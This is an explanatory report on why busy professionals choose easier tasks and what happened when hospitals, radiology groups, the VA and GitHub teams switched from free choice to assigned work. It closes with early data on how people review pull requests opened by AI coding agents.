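Hospital records show that emergency doctors took more easy patients when they were busy, but not why. A busy doctor might enjoy finishing tasks, want to feel that she is making progress, or be too tired for a hard case. KC and colleagues ran laboratory experiments to find out, and their answer changed between the 2017 draft and the published article.

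### Typing with a song on

In the draft's main experiment, KC and colleagues paid 232 people from a university's subject pool $20 each. Participants first had three minutes to type out as much as they could of a book page shown sideways. While typing, half of them, the high-workload group, also listened to a song and counted how often five words came up in it. Everyone then rated their sense of progress and how good they felt about completing the task.

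Next, participants chose between two versions of a puzzle in which they had to make English words from sets of letters. The instructions said that most people found one version difficult and the other rather easy. In the high-workload group, 16 of 111 people (14.4%) chose the difficult version, compared with 47 of 121 (38.8%) in the low-workload group. Everyone then got the same puzzle, whatever they had chosen.

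Two pilot studies also found that students who had to imagine being very busy chose easier tasks more often than a control group did. In the first, 13 of 25 chose the easiest of three tasks, compared with 6 of 25 in the control group. In the second, 35 of 43 chose the easier of two tasks, compared with 27 of 45 in the control group. However, imagining being busy is a weak substitute for being busy, and some students may have guessed what the researchers expected.

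The main experiment gave one group real extra work, but they had finished it by the time they chose their next task, so both groups had the same amount left to do. The experiment therefore tests whether people avoid a hard task after a demanding one. An emergency doctor with eight patients is in a different situation, because she still has to care for all eight when she picks the ninth.

The experiment also can't show that people wanted to finish sooner, because the instructions called one version easier, not shorter. Participants knew they would be scored on the number of words they made, so choosing the easy version was a sensible way to get a good score.

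### From good feelings to fatigue

The draft attributes the choices to the good feelings that people get from completing work. KC and colleagues expected the high-workload group to feel that they had accomplished more, and to choose an easy task to keep that feeling going. But on a seven-point scale, this group rated their good feelings lower than the other group did (3.26 on average, compared with 4.25), and their sense of progress lower too (3.20, compared with 4.33).

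The case for good feelings rests on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. It has two links here:

- the song lowered good feelings by 0.99 points;
- each extra point of good feeling raised the log odds of choosing the difficult version by 0.20, which is 22% higher odds.

Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.20, so good feelings account for roughly 15% of the total difference between the groups, which is 1.33 in log odds. People who felt good were also more likely to choose the difficult version, contrary to the draft's explanation. It seems more likely that discouraged people were avoiding another struggle than that happy people were seeking another success.

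Even the 15% is uncertain, because KC and colleagues randomised who heard the song but not how people felt afterwards. Someone who struggles with words might feel bad about the typing and also avoid a hard word puzzle, without the feeling causing the choice.

In the draft, KC and colleagues found no support for the idea that a sense of progress explained why people chose easier tasks. In the published abstract, they attribute the choices to fatigue and a sense of progress, and no longer mention good feelings. They also tested stress and found that it did not explain the choices.

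The published result seems to come from a new experiment with the same typing and song, because the draft doesn't mention a question about fatigue. According to Fast Company, 76% of the high-workload group and 64% of the low-workload group chose the easy task. The figures in the draft are 85.6% and 61.2%, so the gap between the groups fell from about 24 percentage points to 12.

In both versions, people tended to choose an easy task after a demanding one, but progress was rejected as the explanation in one version and endorsed in the other. Even if the data are completely reliable, it remains unclear why people chose the easy task.

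What a manager should do depends on why workers choose easier tasks. The draft suggests breaking hard tasks into smaller pieces so that workers get the "completion high" more often. That might help workers who want to see progress, but it won't do much for those who are exhausted and need a break. Maryam Kouchaki, a co-author, recommended a mix of easy and hard tasks to Fast Company, but said this was her intuition and that they had no data on it.

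### Who held the data

Francesca Gino ran the laboratory part of the study. Her other work has been the subject of research misconduct findings, which she disputes. Bradley Staats wrote in an August 2023 statement on Many Co-Authors that Gino was responsible for collecting and analysing the laboratory data and had no part in collecting, analysing or reviewing the hospital data.

All three of her co-authors say they never had the raw laboratory data. Kouchaki says she doesn't have the data needed to reproduce the published results, and KC and Staats say they aren't sure whether they have it. These answers are about the published article and don't separately cover the draft's experiments.

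The co-authors therefore can't vouch for the laboratory data from their own records, though none of this shows that anything is wrong with the data. The journal's page for the article has no retraction notice, but that isn't evidence that anyone has checked the experiment.

The draft's text and table are inconsistent about how many words the high-workload group copied. According to the text, the group copied fewer words, which is given as evidence that the song made the task harder. In the table, the same group copied more, averaging 83.9 words compared with 72.7. Someone may have swapped two labels, but finding out which version is right would require the raw data.

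The popular claim that ticking a box makes people happier has a related origin, a quote in The Muse from Gino and Staats about research they had not yet published. It is safest to set all of this aside and see what other experiments support.

### Small jobs and small debts

The "smaller tasks trap" experiments most closely resemble a self-selected queue. Rusou and colleagues gave students a list of 30 apartments and 15 minutes to look up information about them in a paper price list. Each of the 15 small tasks required three items and earned 1 point, while each of the 15 large tasks required nine items and earned 4 points. The large tasks earned a third more points per item. Points gave students entries in lotteries for shopping coupons, and the students knew there wasn't time to do all the tasks.

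In the first study, with 111 students, the researchers told one group to start with small tasks and another to start with large ones. The small-first group earned 8.8 points on average and the large-first group 15.2. Large tasks gave more points per item, but that explains only part of the gap, because the large-first group also looked up 31% more items.

A likely reason is that each new apartment took time to choose and to find in the price list. If each apartment took a fixed amount of time plus a set time per item, the group averages imply about 38 seconds per apartment and 22 seconds per item, ignoring work that students left unfinished at the end. The small-first group spent the fixed time more than twice as often. The radiologists who searched their lists for short scans may have lost time in a similar way.

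The preference for small tasks was weaker than the name "trap" suggests. In a third group of 41 students who chose freely, 22 started with a small task, about what chance would produce. In the second study, 89 of 136 students (65%) started with a small task, which is clearly above chance. Across the two studies, over a third of students started with a large task.

Students mostly stuck with the task size they started with. In the second study, those who started with a small task chose small tasks 84% of the time afterwards, compared with 21% for those who started with a large one. Some may have repeated what they had just done, much as the radiologists favoured scans similar to the last one. If so, a count of small tasks would overstate how often students chose a task because it was easy.

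The game also can't separate the possible motives for choosing small tasks, which took less effort and less time and let students finish more tasks. Rusou and colleagues suggest all three as reasons and acknowledge that the mechanism is unclear. Students who described themselves as more rational thinkers chose fewer small tasks, but the correlation was −0.24, so thinking style accounted for less than 6% of the variation in their choices.

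Debt is a useful comparison because paying $500 towards a large debt takes no more effort than paying $500 towards a small one, so people who pay off the small debt first can't be doing it to avoid effort. For example, someone with $500 to spare might owe $500 at 5% interest and $5,000 at 20%. Paying off the small debt would save $25 a year in interest, while putting the money towards the large one would save $100.

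In experiments by Amar, Ariely and others (2011), as summarised by Rusou and colleagues, people with several debts mainly wanted to pay off the small ones first, whatever the interest rates, even when this was a worse way to reduce their total debt. This is some of the best evidence that people value finishing something for its own sake. But Moty Amar and Shahar Ayal worked on both the debt and the apartment experiments, so the two sets of experiments aren't fully independent.

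Real borrowers seem to make a different mistake. Gathergood, Mahoney and others (2019) found that people with several credit cards split their repayments roughly in proportion to what they owed on each. This also ignores interest rates, but it sends more money to the larger debt rather than clearing the smaller one first. The wish to close an account may have less influence on repayments when a typical monthly payment isn't enough to close any of them.

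### Deadlines that don't bind

People also choose tasks that merely look urgent. Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018) call this the mere-urgency effect, and *Getting Your Team to Do More Than Meet Deadlines* (Blank, Giurge and colleagues, 2019) reports that it appeared across five experiments. According to Government Executive (2018), people chose between a job with a short deadline and a better-paid one with a longer deadline. The job took three minutes and the short deadline was ten minutes, so the deadline put no real pressure on anyone. More people still chose the job with the short deadline, in one case for a $20 gift card instead of a $25 one.

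Blank and colleagues describe the effect as doing whatever is easiest or due first, but these are separate motives. A reviewer who prioritizes the nearest deadline will take a hard case first if it is due first. She will seem to prefer easy cases only if they are due sooner.

According to Medical Xpress (2018), the effect is stronger in people who think of themselves as generally busy, and weaker when researchers remind them of the payoffs at the moment of choice. The article also describes related research by Zhu and other co-authors, who argue that a long deadline makes people expect a task to be difficult, which can lead them to put it off or give up on it. A routine scan with a long deadline could therefore seem like more work than it is, although these experiments did not involve reading scans.

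### Effort, tiredness and the finish line

The explanation that people avoid mental effort has the firmest support outside the disputed data. Rusou and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred the less demanding option even when they thought it would make the session longer, and others in which people gave up rewards to avoid a demanding task. People who expected a longer session can't have been trying to save time. This matters for case review because easy cases are usually, but not always, quick. A reviewer who dislikes mental effort might prefer ten minutes of routine measuring to a five-minute scan that requires a difficult judgment.

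Stress can strengthen the preference for easier tasks. McGill University describes a study in which people under acute stress were less willing to choose a more demanding task, even though they performed just as well on it as people who weren't stressed. KC and colleagues found that stress didn't explain the choices in their experiment, but they relied on how stressed people said they felt after typing, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

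The evidence on fatigue is weaker. Bos, Barnes and colleagues (2021) found that participants chose a hard task less often as the session went on. Tiredness could explain this, but so could boredom or learning that the hard task wasn't worth the effort.

Research on progress mostly concerns how people feel while they work, not what they choose next. Fatovic's *Anticipating End & Performance* describes a computer test in which half of 80 Tel Aviv students could see how much they had completed. Those students performed better, took shorter breaks and reported less fatigue. In research by Ying Zeng, however, people felt more drained the closer they got to the end of a tedious task (University of Colorado Boulder, *How to survive mundane tasks without feeling drained*, 2025). The researchers controlled for time spent, according to the Smith School of Business, so longer work alone doesn't explain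 the result.

Both findings could be true, because the students compared knowing one's progress with not knowing it, while Zeng's research compared earlier and later points in the same task. But together they cast doubt on the idea that getting closer to the end always feels good.

*The Completion over Progression Effect* (Guo, 2024) tested the choice more directly. In two studies, people preferred completing a task to making progress on it, and the preference was stronger in people with a greater urge to finish what they start. This agrees with the debt experiments, but Guo's work is a conference poster whose abstract gives no figures.

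Without the disputed data, there is good support for avoiding effort, some for wanting to finish things and for responding to apparent urgency, and less for fatigue. A sense of progress is the least certain reason for choosing an easy task. The link with workload loses the most support. The stress study and the stronger mere-urgency effect in busy people make it plausible that busy people choose easier work, but neither involved increasing people's workload and then measuring their choices between easy and hard tasks.

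### Students, doctors and imaginary patients

Most of these experiments used students or other volunteers who had little at stake, and nobody was harmed if they left the harder tasks undone. A doctor has years of training in putting the sickest patients first, colleagues who notice what she leaves, and legal responsibility for her patients. The experiments can show that people generally have a motive to choose easier tasks, but not how much of that motive remains under a doctor's working conditions.

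In *Modeling Task Scheduling Decisions of Emergency Department Physicians* (2019), Barg-Walkow, Thomas and colleagues asked emergency physicians at two levels of experience to rank ten sets of three tasks in the order they would do them. The tasks differed in priority, difficulty, salience (how much a task stands out) and engagement (how interesting it is). The researchers then tested which decision rule best reproduced each group's rankings.

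The two rules that did best were to weigh the attributes equally and to consider only priority. Suppose one task is urgent but hard, dull and easy to overlook, while another is less urgent but easy, interesting and prominent. A doctor who weighs the attributes equally does the easy task first, while one who considers only priority starts with the urgent task.

The equal-weight rule best fitted the less experienced doctors, and a rule based on priority alone best fitted the more experienced ones. Experience may teach doctors to ignore how hard or interesting a task is, but the study compared different doctors and didn't follow the same ones over time. Each set also had only three tasks, so the two rules will often produce the same order, which makes them harder to tell apart.

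This result is compatible with the teleradiology study, in which doctors departed from their assigned order more as they gained experience. A doctor who follows priority will often have to depart from the order of a list.

The ranking exercise probably makes doctors look more disciplined than they are at work. Researchers described each task's attributes, whereas doctors reading a real tracking board have to guess how difficult a patient will be. Nobody doing the exercise had other patients waiting or had been on duty all night. A doctor may sincerely rank the sickest patient first, believing that is the right choice, and still choose a patient with a sprained ankle when tired at the end of a shift.

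Even among trained professionals, putting off a hard task can lower the quality of the work as well as delay it, according to a study of auditing by Christian Peters and Bart Dierynck, reported in the Wisconsin School of Business's *The Bias That Makes Tough Audit Tasks Even Tougher* (2026). The radiology and emergency studies measured mainly time and output, so they could have missed a drop in quality.

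## What changed when cases were assigned instead of chosen

Managers can keep staff from picking the easy cases by assigning cases instead. Some hospitals have done this, and thousands of software teams have switched on a feature that assigns tasks automatically. Work mostly became faster or more evenly shared afterwards. But hardly anyone recorded which cases people had been choosing before, so it is difficult to tell how much of the improvement came from ending cherry-picking. In one emergency department, doctors worked faster when they divided patients among themselves than when patients were assigned to them.

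### An emergency department that ended free choice

Until June 2012, the charge nurse at Mayo Clinic Arizona's emergency department put patients' charts in a rack in a suggested order, and doctors took whichever chart they wanted. Software then began assigning each patient to a doctor 60 seconds after registration. *Emergency Department Rotational Patient Assignment* (Traub, Stewart and colleagues, 2015) compared the last year of the old system with the first year of the new one. Each year had about 24,000 visits.

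Under the new system, each doctor got three patients in a row just before a shift began and then took turns with colleagues. The software assigned a doctor no patients in the last 90 minutes of the shift and stopped once the doctor had received 16 patients in nine hours. Assignments did not depend on how sick a patient was or how busy the doctor was. Doctors could work at their own pace, but they had to see everyone assigned to them.

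| | Doctors chose | Software assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for a doctor | 39 min | 22 min |
| Median length of stay | 232 min | 207 min |
| Left before seeing a doctor | 0.73% | 0.36% |
| Complaints per 1,000 visits | 9.0 | 5.4 |

The department was also under less strain in the second year. It had more doctors and nurses per patient, and median hospital bed occupancy fell from 92% to 83%. After adjusting for such differences, Traub and colleagues estimated that length of stay fell by 8% rather than 11% (95% confidence interval roughly 6% to 10%). Easier patients can't explain the shorter stays, because the share of patients in the two most urgent categories rose from 10% to 14%.

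Some of the fall in waiting times may come from a change in record-keeping. The recorded wait ended when a doctor claimed a patient on the tracking board, and the new system gave doctors a reason to claim patients who were still in the waiting room. Claiming patients earlier would shorten the recorded wait but not the length of stay.

Short and long waits fell by about the same proportion when cases were assigned. Under the old system, a quarter of patients waited 22 minutes or less and a quarter waited 71 minutes or more. Those figures became 12 and 40, so both fell by about 45%, as did the median. If doctors had been skipping hard patients, the longest waits should have shrunk most when the skipping stopped, and the patients doctors used to pick quickly might even have waited longer. After adjustment, stays were 11% shorter for patients who went home, with no clear change for those the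 hospital admitted, who were presumably sicker on average. Both patterns suggest that ending cherry-picking wasn't the main source of the gain, though neither rules out that doctors cherry-picked under the old system.

Traub and colleagues have a simpler explanation: everyone now knew at once which doctor was responsible for each patient. Previously, nurses had looked after patients who did not yet have a doctor. If this explanation is right, other ways of involving a doctor early should also help. *Physician in Triage Versus Rotational Patient Assignment* (Traub, Bartley and colleagues, 2016) found no significant difference between rotation and a system that put a doctor in triage. But the confidence interval for the difference in length of stay ran from 3.6% in one direction to 15.2% in the other, so the two systems may not be equally good.

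### Assigning the same patients earlier

*The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* (Song, Tucker and Murrell, 2013) studied a Kaiser Permanente emergency department in South Sacramento that replaced a common queue with a separate queue for each doctor in August 2008. A triage nurse assigned patients to doctors in rotation both before and after the change, so it wasn't a move from choosing to assignment. The department had adopted the rotation partly to stop doctors from unfairly selecting the easier patients.

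Under the new system, the nurse assigned a doctor at triage instead of waiting until a bed came free, so doctors could see on their screens which patients in the waiting room were theirs. Each doctor also got six beds, two hallway trolleys and two designated nurses.

Song and colleagues compared the main department with the area for minor cases, where assignment had not changed. In the draft, which covers 231,081 patients, the new system shortened stays by 10%, or 32 minutes for a typical patient. The published version of *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* gives 17%, or 39 minutes, for a patient of medium severity. Only four of those minutes came from a shorter wait for a doctor, so nearly all of the time was saved after treatment began.

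Song and colleagues suggest that doctors under the old system slowed down towards the end of a shift. Doctors got no new patients in the last two hours, so one whose beds stayed full until then would avoid another patient. Under the new system, the people in the waiting room were already assigned to a doctor, and a slow doctor only kept her own patients waiting. Discharges per hour did rise more in the two hours before the cutoff than in the final two hours, but the difference was only 0.05 patients an hour. That is one patient every ten shifts, far too few to explain a saving of half an hour per patient. The beds and nurses that came with the new system may have mattered more.

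Patients were no less likely to get an X-ray after the change, and deaths in the department fell, so the shorter stays don't seem to have come from providing less care. The comparison with the minor-cases area is imperfect because that area treats different patients and might have responded differently to other changes in those years.

### Doctors who were faster when they chose

*Teamwork and Moral Hazard* (Chan, 2016) reports the contrary result. The figures here are from the 2014 draft, *Teamwork and Moral Hazard among Emergency Department Physicians*, which covers 380,699 visits to a large academic emergency department over six years.

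The department had two treatment areas, called pods. In the Bravo pod, each doctor had her own beds, and a triage nurse decided which doctor got each patient. From March 2010, the two doctors on duty there shared the beds and decided between themselves who took each new patient. The Alpha pod had always worked this way, and most doctors worked in both pods, so Chan could compare the change in Bravo with what happened in Alpha over the same period.

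Stays were 11% to 15% shorter, or 20 to 25 minutes each, when the doctors divided the patients among themselves. In May 2011, the hospital had nurses assign patients in both pods. It reversed the change in January 2012 after finding that it had made the department less efficient.

Chan attributes almost the whole difference to "foot-dragging", keeping a patient longer than necessary to look busy and avoid the next one. A small model shows how a doctor can benefit from this. Two doctors have one patient each, and a third patient will arrive at a random moment. Each patient needs either a short time *S* or a long time *L*. The nurse can see which doctors still have a patient, but not how much work that patient needs. If only one doctor is free, the nurse gives her the new patient with probability *π* (more than ½). If both are free or both are busy, each is equally likely to get the new patient.

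A doctor whose patient needs only the short time can pretend to have a long one. Keeping the patient *x* minutes too long costs her *x*², and getting the newcomer costs her *K*. The newcomer arrives in any given minute with probability 1/(*L* − *S*), and looking busy at that moment lowers her chance of getting the newcomer by *π* − ½. She stalls until one more minute costs her as much as it saves, which happens when 2*x* = *K*(*π* − ½)/(*L* − *S*), or

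*x* = *K*(*π* − ½) / [2(*L* − *S*)].

Suppose short cases take 60 minutes and long ones 120, *π* is 0.9, and the doctor minds getting the newcomer as much as discharging her patient an hour late (*K* = 60² = 3,600). She would then stall for 12 minutes (3,600 × 0.4 / 120). If the nurse assigned the newcomer by coin toss, *π* would be ½ and nobody would stall, but a busy doctor would get the newcomer as often as a free one.

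Doctors have more reason to stall when more work is on its way, so Chan looked at how long they kept their current patients when the waiting room filled up with people the nurse had not yet sent to either pod. Stays grew by 0.6% for each additional patient who had arrived in the past hour when the nurse assigned patients, but didn't grow when the doctors divided the patients themselves. Once Chan accounted for this response, the remaining difference between the two systems was indistinguishable from zero.

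Under nurse assignment, the response to a filling waiting room was about five times as strong when a doctor had no colleague in the same pod. The response also appeared in the shared pods when a doctor worked there alone, since the nurse was then in effect choosing the doctor. It disappeared when only one doctor was on duty in the whole department and had nobody to leave the work to. This combination is hard to explain medically. Doctors who sit near each other can tell whether a colleague is really busy, and they apparently don't like to be seen stalling.

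Chan found no detectable difference in deaths, admissions, return visits or the tests doctors ordered, which fits with doctors simply delaying discharge. The estimate for deaths is too imprecise to rule out a small increase.

### Why the emergency results fit together

Stanford FSI's *Increasing efficiency in the ER though teamwork among physicians* attributes Chan's result to simply allowing doctors to choose patients. But the result depends on the kind of assignment, so it doesn't show that free choice is better than assignment in general.

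| | Old system | New system | Change in length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traub and colleagues | Doctors choose from one rack | Software assigns in rotation on arrival | −8% |
| Song and colleagues | Nurse assigns in rotation when a bed is free | Nurse assigns in rotation at triage | −10% (draft), −17% (published) |
| Chan | Nurse assigns to a doctor's own beds | Two doctors share beds and divide patients | −11% to −15% |

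Under all three of the old systems, a doctor could get less work by being slow. The Mayo software removed this advantage by assigning patients in rotation however busy a doctor looked, much like the coin toss in Chan's model. The Sacramento department removed it by assigning patients before a doctor could stall. In Chan's hospital, stalling became harder because a colleague could see what was going on.

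Mayo doctors also worked in small groups. The department had 52 to 62 hours of doctors' time per day, an average of between two and three doctors at once, so they too could probably see what their colleagues were doing. Rotation still did better than choice there. Traub and colleagues, who cite Chan's work, suggest that letting doctors choose may be better than having nurses assign patients, but not the best system available. That would make rotation the fastest, free choice second and assignment by a nurse the slowest. This ranking is only a plausible guess, because no hospital has compared all three.

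Chan's study also doesn't show that doctors treat hard patients fairly when they choose their own. It measures how long patients stayed once they reached the pod, not which ones doctors took first. The average time until a doctor's first order didn't rise when doctors divided the patients among themselves, so they weren't generally waiting for each other to act. But that average could stay the same even if easy patients waited less and hard ones waited more.

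### A partly automated list in radiology

At Texas Children's Hospital, neuroradiologists had complained that some colleagues read too little and others preferred the quick scans. From December 2020, software assigned non-urgent MRI and CT scans to individual radiologists every three minutes during weekday working hours. Urgent scans stayed in a shared pool. *Automated Assignment Tool May Make Radiologists' Workloads More Equitable* (McKee, 2021) describes a radiology conference presentation that compared the first three months of 2020 with the same months of 2021.

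Radiologists' hourly output, measured in work RVUs, became more even. Its standard deviation fell by 26%, and the gap between the highest and lowest fell by 18%. The four least productive radiologists produced more per hour, and the four most productive produced less.

That last result is weaker evidence than it seems. Luck helps put people at the top or bottom of a ranking, so those at the bottom tend to do better in the next period and those at the top tend to do worse. Luck alone wouldn't make the whole group more alike, so the fall in the standard deviation is better evidence. That fall is what one would expect if some radiologists had been picking scans that paid well for the time they took, but those radiologists could equally have been working harder, with their colleagues happy to let them.

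The average turnaround time for urgent scans fell from 83 to 59 minutes, while for non-urgent scans it went from 142 to 144. Radiologists could still choose among the urgent scans, so removing choice can't have sped those up directly. Perhaps radiologists had less reason to hunt through the non-urgent scans and got to the urgent ones sooner. The overall average, weighted by the number of scans, went from 131 minutes to 129. The department seems to have changed which scans waited, with little effect on average turnaround. The pandemic began between the two periods and may have affected staffing and the mix of patients.

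The study of the cancer centre that moved from a shared pool to fully automatic assignment reports fewer interruptions for its radiologists, but it doesn't show whether they had been avoiding hard scans. Bergey, the practice head who described "stopper cases", told Health Imaging that automatic distribution let her group manage with fewer radiologists and made them more satisfied. She gave no before-and-after figures, and the article promotes this kind of software.

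### Disability claims that nobody chose

The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), which decides disability claims from US veterans, had just over 550,000 claims pending in June 2014, according to testimony by the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general (VA OIG, 2014). The Washington Examiner's *Fast tracking claims helped Veterans Affairs backlog stats but hurt disabled vets* cites Linda Halliday, an assistant inspector general, for several accusations against claims staff, including that they cherry-picked easy cases and left the harder ones to linger. The accusation doesn't include a rate of cherry-picking, so there is no baseline for judging how a later reform affected it.

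In 2016, VBA introduced the National Work Queue, which uses preset rules to send claims each day to regional offices with capacity to take them. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, a speaker credited the queue with shorter waits and noted that the backlog had halved since 2013. That period began three years before the queue did, and it included other changes, any of which could have reduced the backlog. By 2014, according to VA OIG's testimony, VBA had introduced mandatory overtime, moved claims between offices to even out the work and begun replacing paper files with electronic ones.

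The queue also assigns claims to offices, which stops an office from keeping only the claims it prefers. Assigning a claim to an office doesn't by itself determine which employee takes it or when.

Automatic distribution still left some of the hardest claims waiting. VA OIG's *Delays Occurred in Some Veterans' Benefits Claims While Awaiting Decision* (2024) examined claims that were at least a year old and ready for a decision on 1 August 2022. The queue had not sent 10,541 of them to any regional office, and most of these had been in the queue for six months or more. Over 99% of the 10,541 needed specialised teams that handle herbicide-related claims. VA OIG also found that the queue's ranking rules had "unintentionally contributed to delays" for some of the oldest claims.

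These claims grew old even though no employee had passed over them for easier ones. Unread chest CTs also pile up this way when the specialists are away.

### Random assignment in software teams

Teams on GitHub, a platform where developers write code together, can have tasks assigned to their members at random. These tasks include pull requests (proposed code changes that need a review) and issues (bug reports or requests from users). In a preliminary draft, *How does the Division of Labor Affect Team Productivity?*, Liu (2025) matched 3,864 teams that adopted random assignment with similar teams that never did.

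After adoption, teams wrote 21% more lines of code, communicated 13% more and received 4% more stars, which users give to projects they like. A smaller share of their pull requests succeeded. Liu attributes the gains to less specialisation, arguing that developers who work on more parts of a project learn from one another.

Liu measures specialisation on a scale from 0, where everyone divides every kind of task equally, to 1, where people concentrate on one kind as much as possible. If two developers each spend three-quarters of their effort on their own kind of task and a quarter on the other's, the index is 0.5. The measure counts reviewing and commenting on a file as well as writing it, so assigning reviews at random will lower the index even if everyone keeps writing the same kind of code. It might also raise the amount of discussion for the same reason.

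Specialising is also different from picking easy tasks, since a developer can specialise in the hardest database problems. The study shows what may happen when random assignment broadens people's work, but not whether they had been avoiding hard tasks.

The teams also did not adopt the feature at random. Liu matched them to a comparison group on average size, task types and output over the previous five months, and reports no sign that the two groups were already diverging. That makes steady growth a less likely explanation, but a new manager might turn on automatic assignment and make several other improvements in the same month. Lines of code and stars are rough measures, too. A team can write more code without making better software, and a project can gain stars for reasons unrelated to who reviews what.

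### What assignment costs

Rotation worked at Mayo in a department where every doctor could treat every kind of patient. Radiologists and claims staff are less interchangeable. Andrew Sher, who led the Texas Children's project, advises other departments not to force radiologists to read scans they aren't comfortable with, and to base the rules on what the radiologists say. Matching cases to expertise reduces the flexibility that assignment is supposed to provide, as the herbicide claims show. If only a few people can handle a certain kind of case, those cases will wait for them however the rest of the list is organised.

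The GitHub results suggest a similar drawback, since specialised teams had slightly more of their code accepted. But those teams also took about a day longer to resolve users' issues, perhaps because fewer people knew enough about the relevant part of the project. Liu points out that specialists' code may be accepted more often because it is better, or because their colleagues know too little about it to reject it. If the second explanation is right, assigning reviewers at random makes review stricter, and the fall in acceptance is partly a benefit.

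Assignment can also waste what the people doing the work know. Suppose four cases arrive together, one that takes 60 minutes followed by three that take 5 minutes each. If software deals them out in turn to two reviewers, reviewer A gets the hard case and an easy one, and reviewer B gets two easy ones. If each works in order, B finishes after 10 minutes, but A's easy case isn't done until minute 65. With a shared list, B would have taken all three easy cases and finished them by minute 15. Sacramento accepted such delays and kept to its rotation even when one doctor had patients waiting and another had an empty bed. A doctor there called the new system the hardest thing the department had ever done, because staff could see patients waiting while there were empty beds they weren't allowed to use.

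A more sophisticated program could take workload into account, and Traub and colleagues suggest trying one that uses acuity and recent arrivals. But in Chan's model, doctors have a reason to keep their patient counts high if those counts determine who gets the next patient. Doctors in the same room can judge how busy their colleagues really are, which software can't easily do from a count.

Doctors at Mayo had mixed feelings about no longer choosing their patients, and described the system as "mercilessly fair". Over a year the work evened out, but on any given day one doctor could get sicker patients than another. They especially disliked being responsible for people in the waiting room before a bed was available. These reports are anecdotal, because the study didn't measure satisfaction. Nobody knows whether resentment would eventually make doctors work more slowly or resign.

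In *The Efficiency of Slacking Off*, Chan finds that emergency doctors accept fewer patients near the end of a shift, and spend less time and more of the hospital's money on those they do accept. Forcing them to take patients until the last minute could make this worse. Chan concludes that, taking all the effects into account, doctors slack off about as much as a well-designed system would allow. The 90-minute cutoff at Mayo and the two-hour cutoff in Sacramento already keep late patients away from doctors who are about to leave.

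Splitting a case between several people can also make it harder to learn from mistakes, because an employee may never see the claim again. Under the National Work Queue, more than one regional office can work on the same claim. The blog post *GAO Audit Finds Gaps In Disability Claims Processing Queue* quotes a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that there were gaps in the guidance for handling claims with errors.

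None of the three emergency departments paid doctors mainly by the case. Mayo and Sacramento paid a fixed amount, and Chan's hospital added a productivity bonus of 10%. Traub and colleagues warn that where pay or other incentives already lead doctors to pick up patients promptly, rotation could do more harm than good. Rotation would still stop doctors paid per case from taking only the profitable ones, but no study has tested this trade-off.

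### Keeping some of the choice

A department can assign cases and still let people pass some of them on. Mayo encouraged doctors to trade patients when this was better for the patient, and reports that trades were rare, though it didn't count them. In Sacramento, one doctor estimated that people saw the patients assigned to them 99% of the time. The exceptions were sensible, such as when a doctor got three critical patients in a row and two colleagues each took one without being asked. At Texas Children's, the assigned radiologist read 91% of the scans. The rest may include handovers, scans outside the radiologist's expertise, and scans the radiologist didn't want to read.

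Even a small allowance for skipping cases can let a reviewer avoid all the hard ones. In the earlier queueing example, one case in sixteen (about 6%) was hard, so a reviewer who could pass on 9% of her cases would never have to do a hard one. Limiting the number of skips is therefore less useful than it seems, unless somebody also checks which cases people skip and who ends up with them. A limit on skipped minutes of expected work would be stricter. Hard cases make up 44% of the work in that example, so a reviewer who could pass on 9% of her expected minutes would still have to do about four in five of the hard ones.

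Another option is to leave the list open but move any case that has waited too long to the top or assign it to a named person. This is much milder than the untested proposal to hide well-paid scans from radiologists. Hard cases then won't wait indefinitely, provided that someone qualified has time for them. However, reviewers may learn to ignore hard cases until the deadline approaches, which would make the deadline the normal wait.

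Escalating hard cases also delays other cases. In the same queueing example, every hour cut from a hard case's wait adds twelve hours to the combined wait of the easy ones. Something similar happened when the Veterans Affairs department fast-tracked its oldest disability claims. According to the Washington Examiner, the inspector general found that this made veterans wait longer to resolve their cases while falsely improving the agency's statistics. An agency that measures itself by the age of its oldest cases will be tempted to get them off the list in any way it can.

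The third approach lets people choose their cases but changes how much credit each case earns. Bergey's practice credits radiologists in minutes of expected work instead of RVUs. Its software estimates how complex a scan will be from details such as the patient's age and other illnesses. If a 4-minute head CT earns 4 minutes of credit and a 10-minute chest CT earns 10, both earn the same credit per minute. Bergey says people call the readers who end up with the slow scans "garbage cans". Under this system, those readers would at least get credit for the extra time expected.

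Credit has to be based on expected time, because crediting actual time would reward the stalling that Chan found. The estimates also have to be at least as good as the readers' own. Suppose the software gives 10 minutes of credit for every follow-up chest CT, but an experienced radiologist can tell from the list that one will take 6 minutes and another 20. She would earn about 1.7 minutes of credit per minute of work on the first and 0.5 on the second, so she still has a reason to pick the first. Better estimates would shrink that gap, but no published trial shows how much cherry-picking would remain. Some probably would, since people in the laboratory chose smaller tasks even when larger ones paid more for the same effort.

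## What is recorded about people reviewing the work of AI agents

Many software teams already review AI agents' work, but no study seems to have recorded which other items were waiting when a reviewer picked one. Existing records show how long agents' work waited and what happened to it, which only hints at whether people chose the easy items first.

The best of these records come from code review, where each case is a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. A reviewer may comment on the change or ask for revisions, and eventually somebody merges it or closes the request unmerged. A team's open pull requests form a shared pool unless the team assigns reviewers automatically, as some on GitHub do.

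Many of the studies use AIDev, a public dataset of GitHub pull requests opened by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The most-used subset has 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 popular projects, opened between December 2024 and July 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the acceptance rates from this data are dated.

### Fast merges without a reviewer

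Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that projects merged 71.5% of these pull requests, closed 21.6% unmerged and left 6.9% open. The median time to a decision was under an hour for Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot.

Many of Codex's pull requests had no reviewer, so a decision within an hour doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers were picking its work first. According to Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, 57.7% of the merged ones were merged within six minutes of being opened. Those that drew a review or a comment took a median of 2.2 hours. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the pull requests in the subset, though it notes that a maintainer can inspect a change without leaving a trace.

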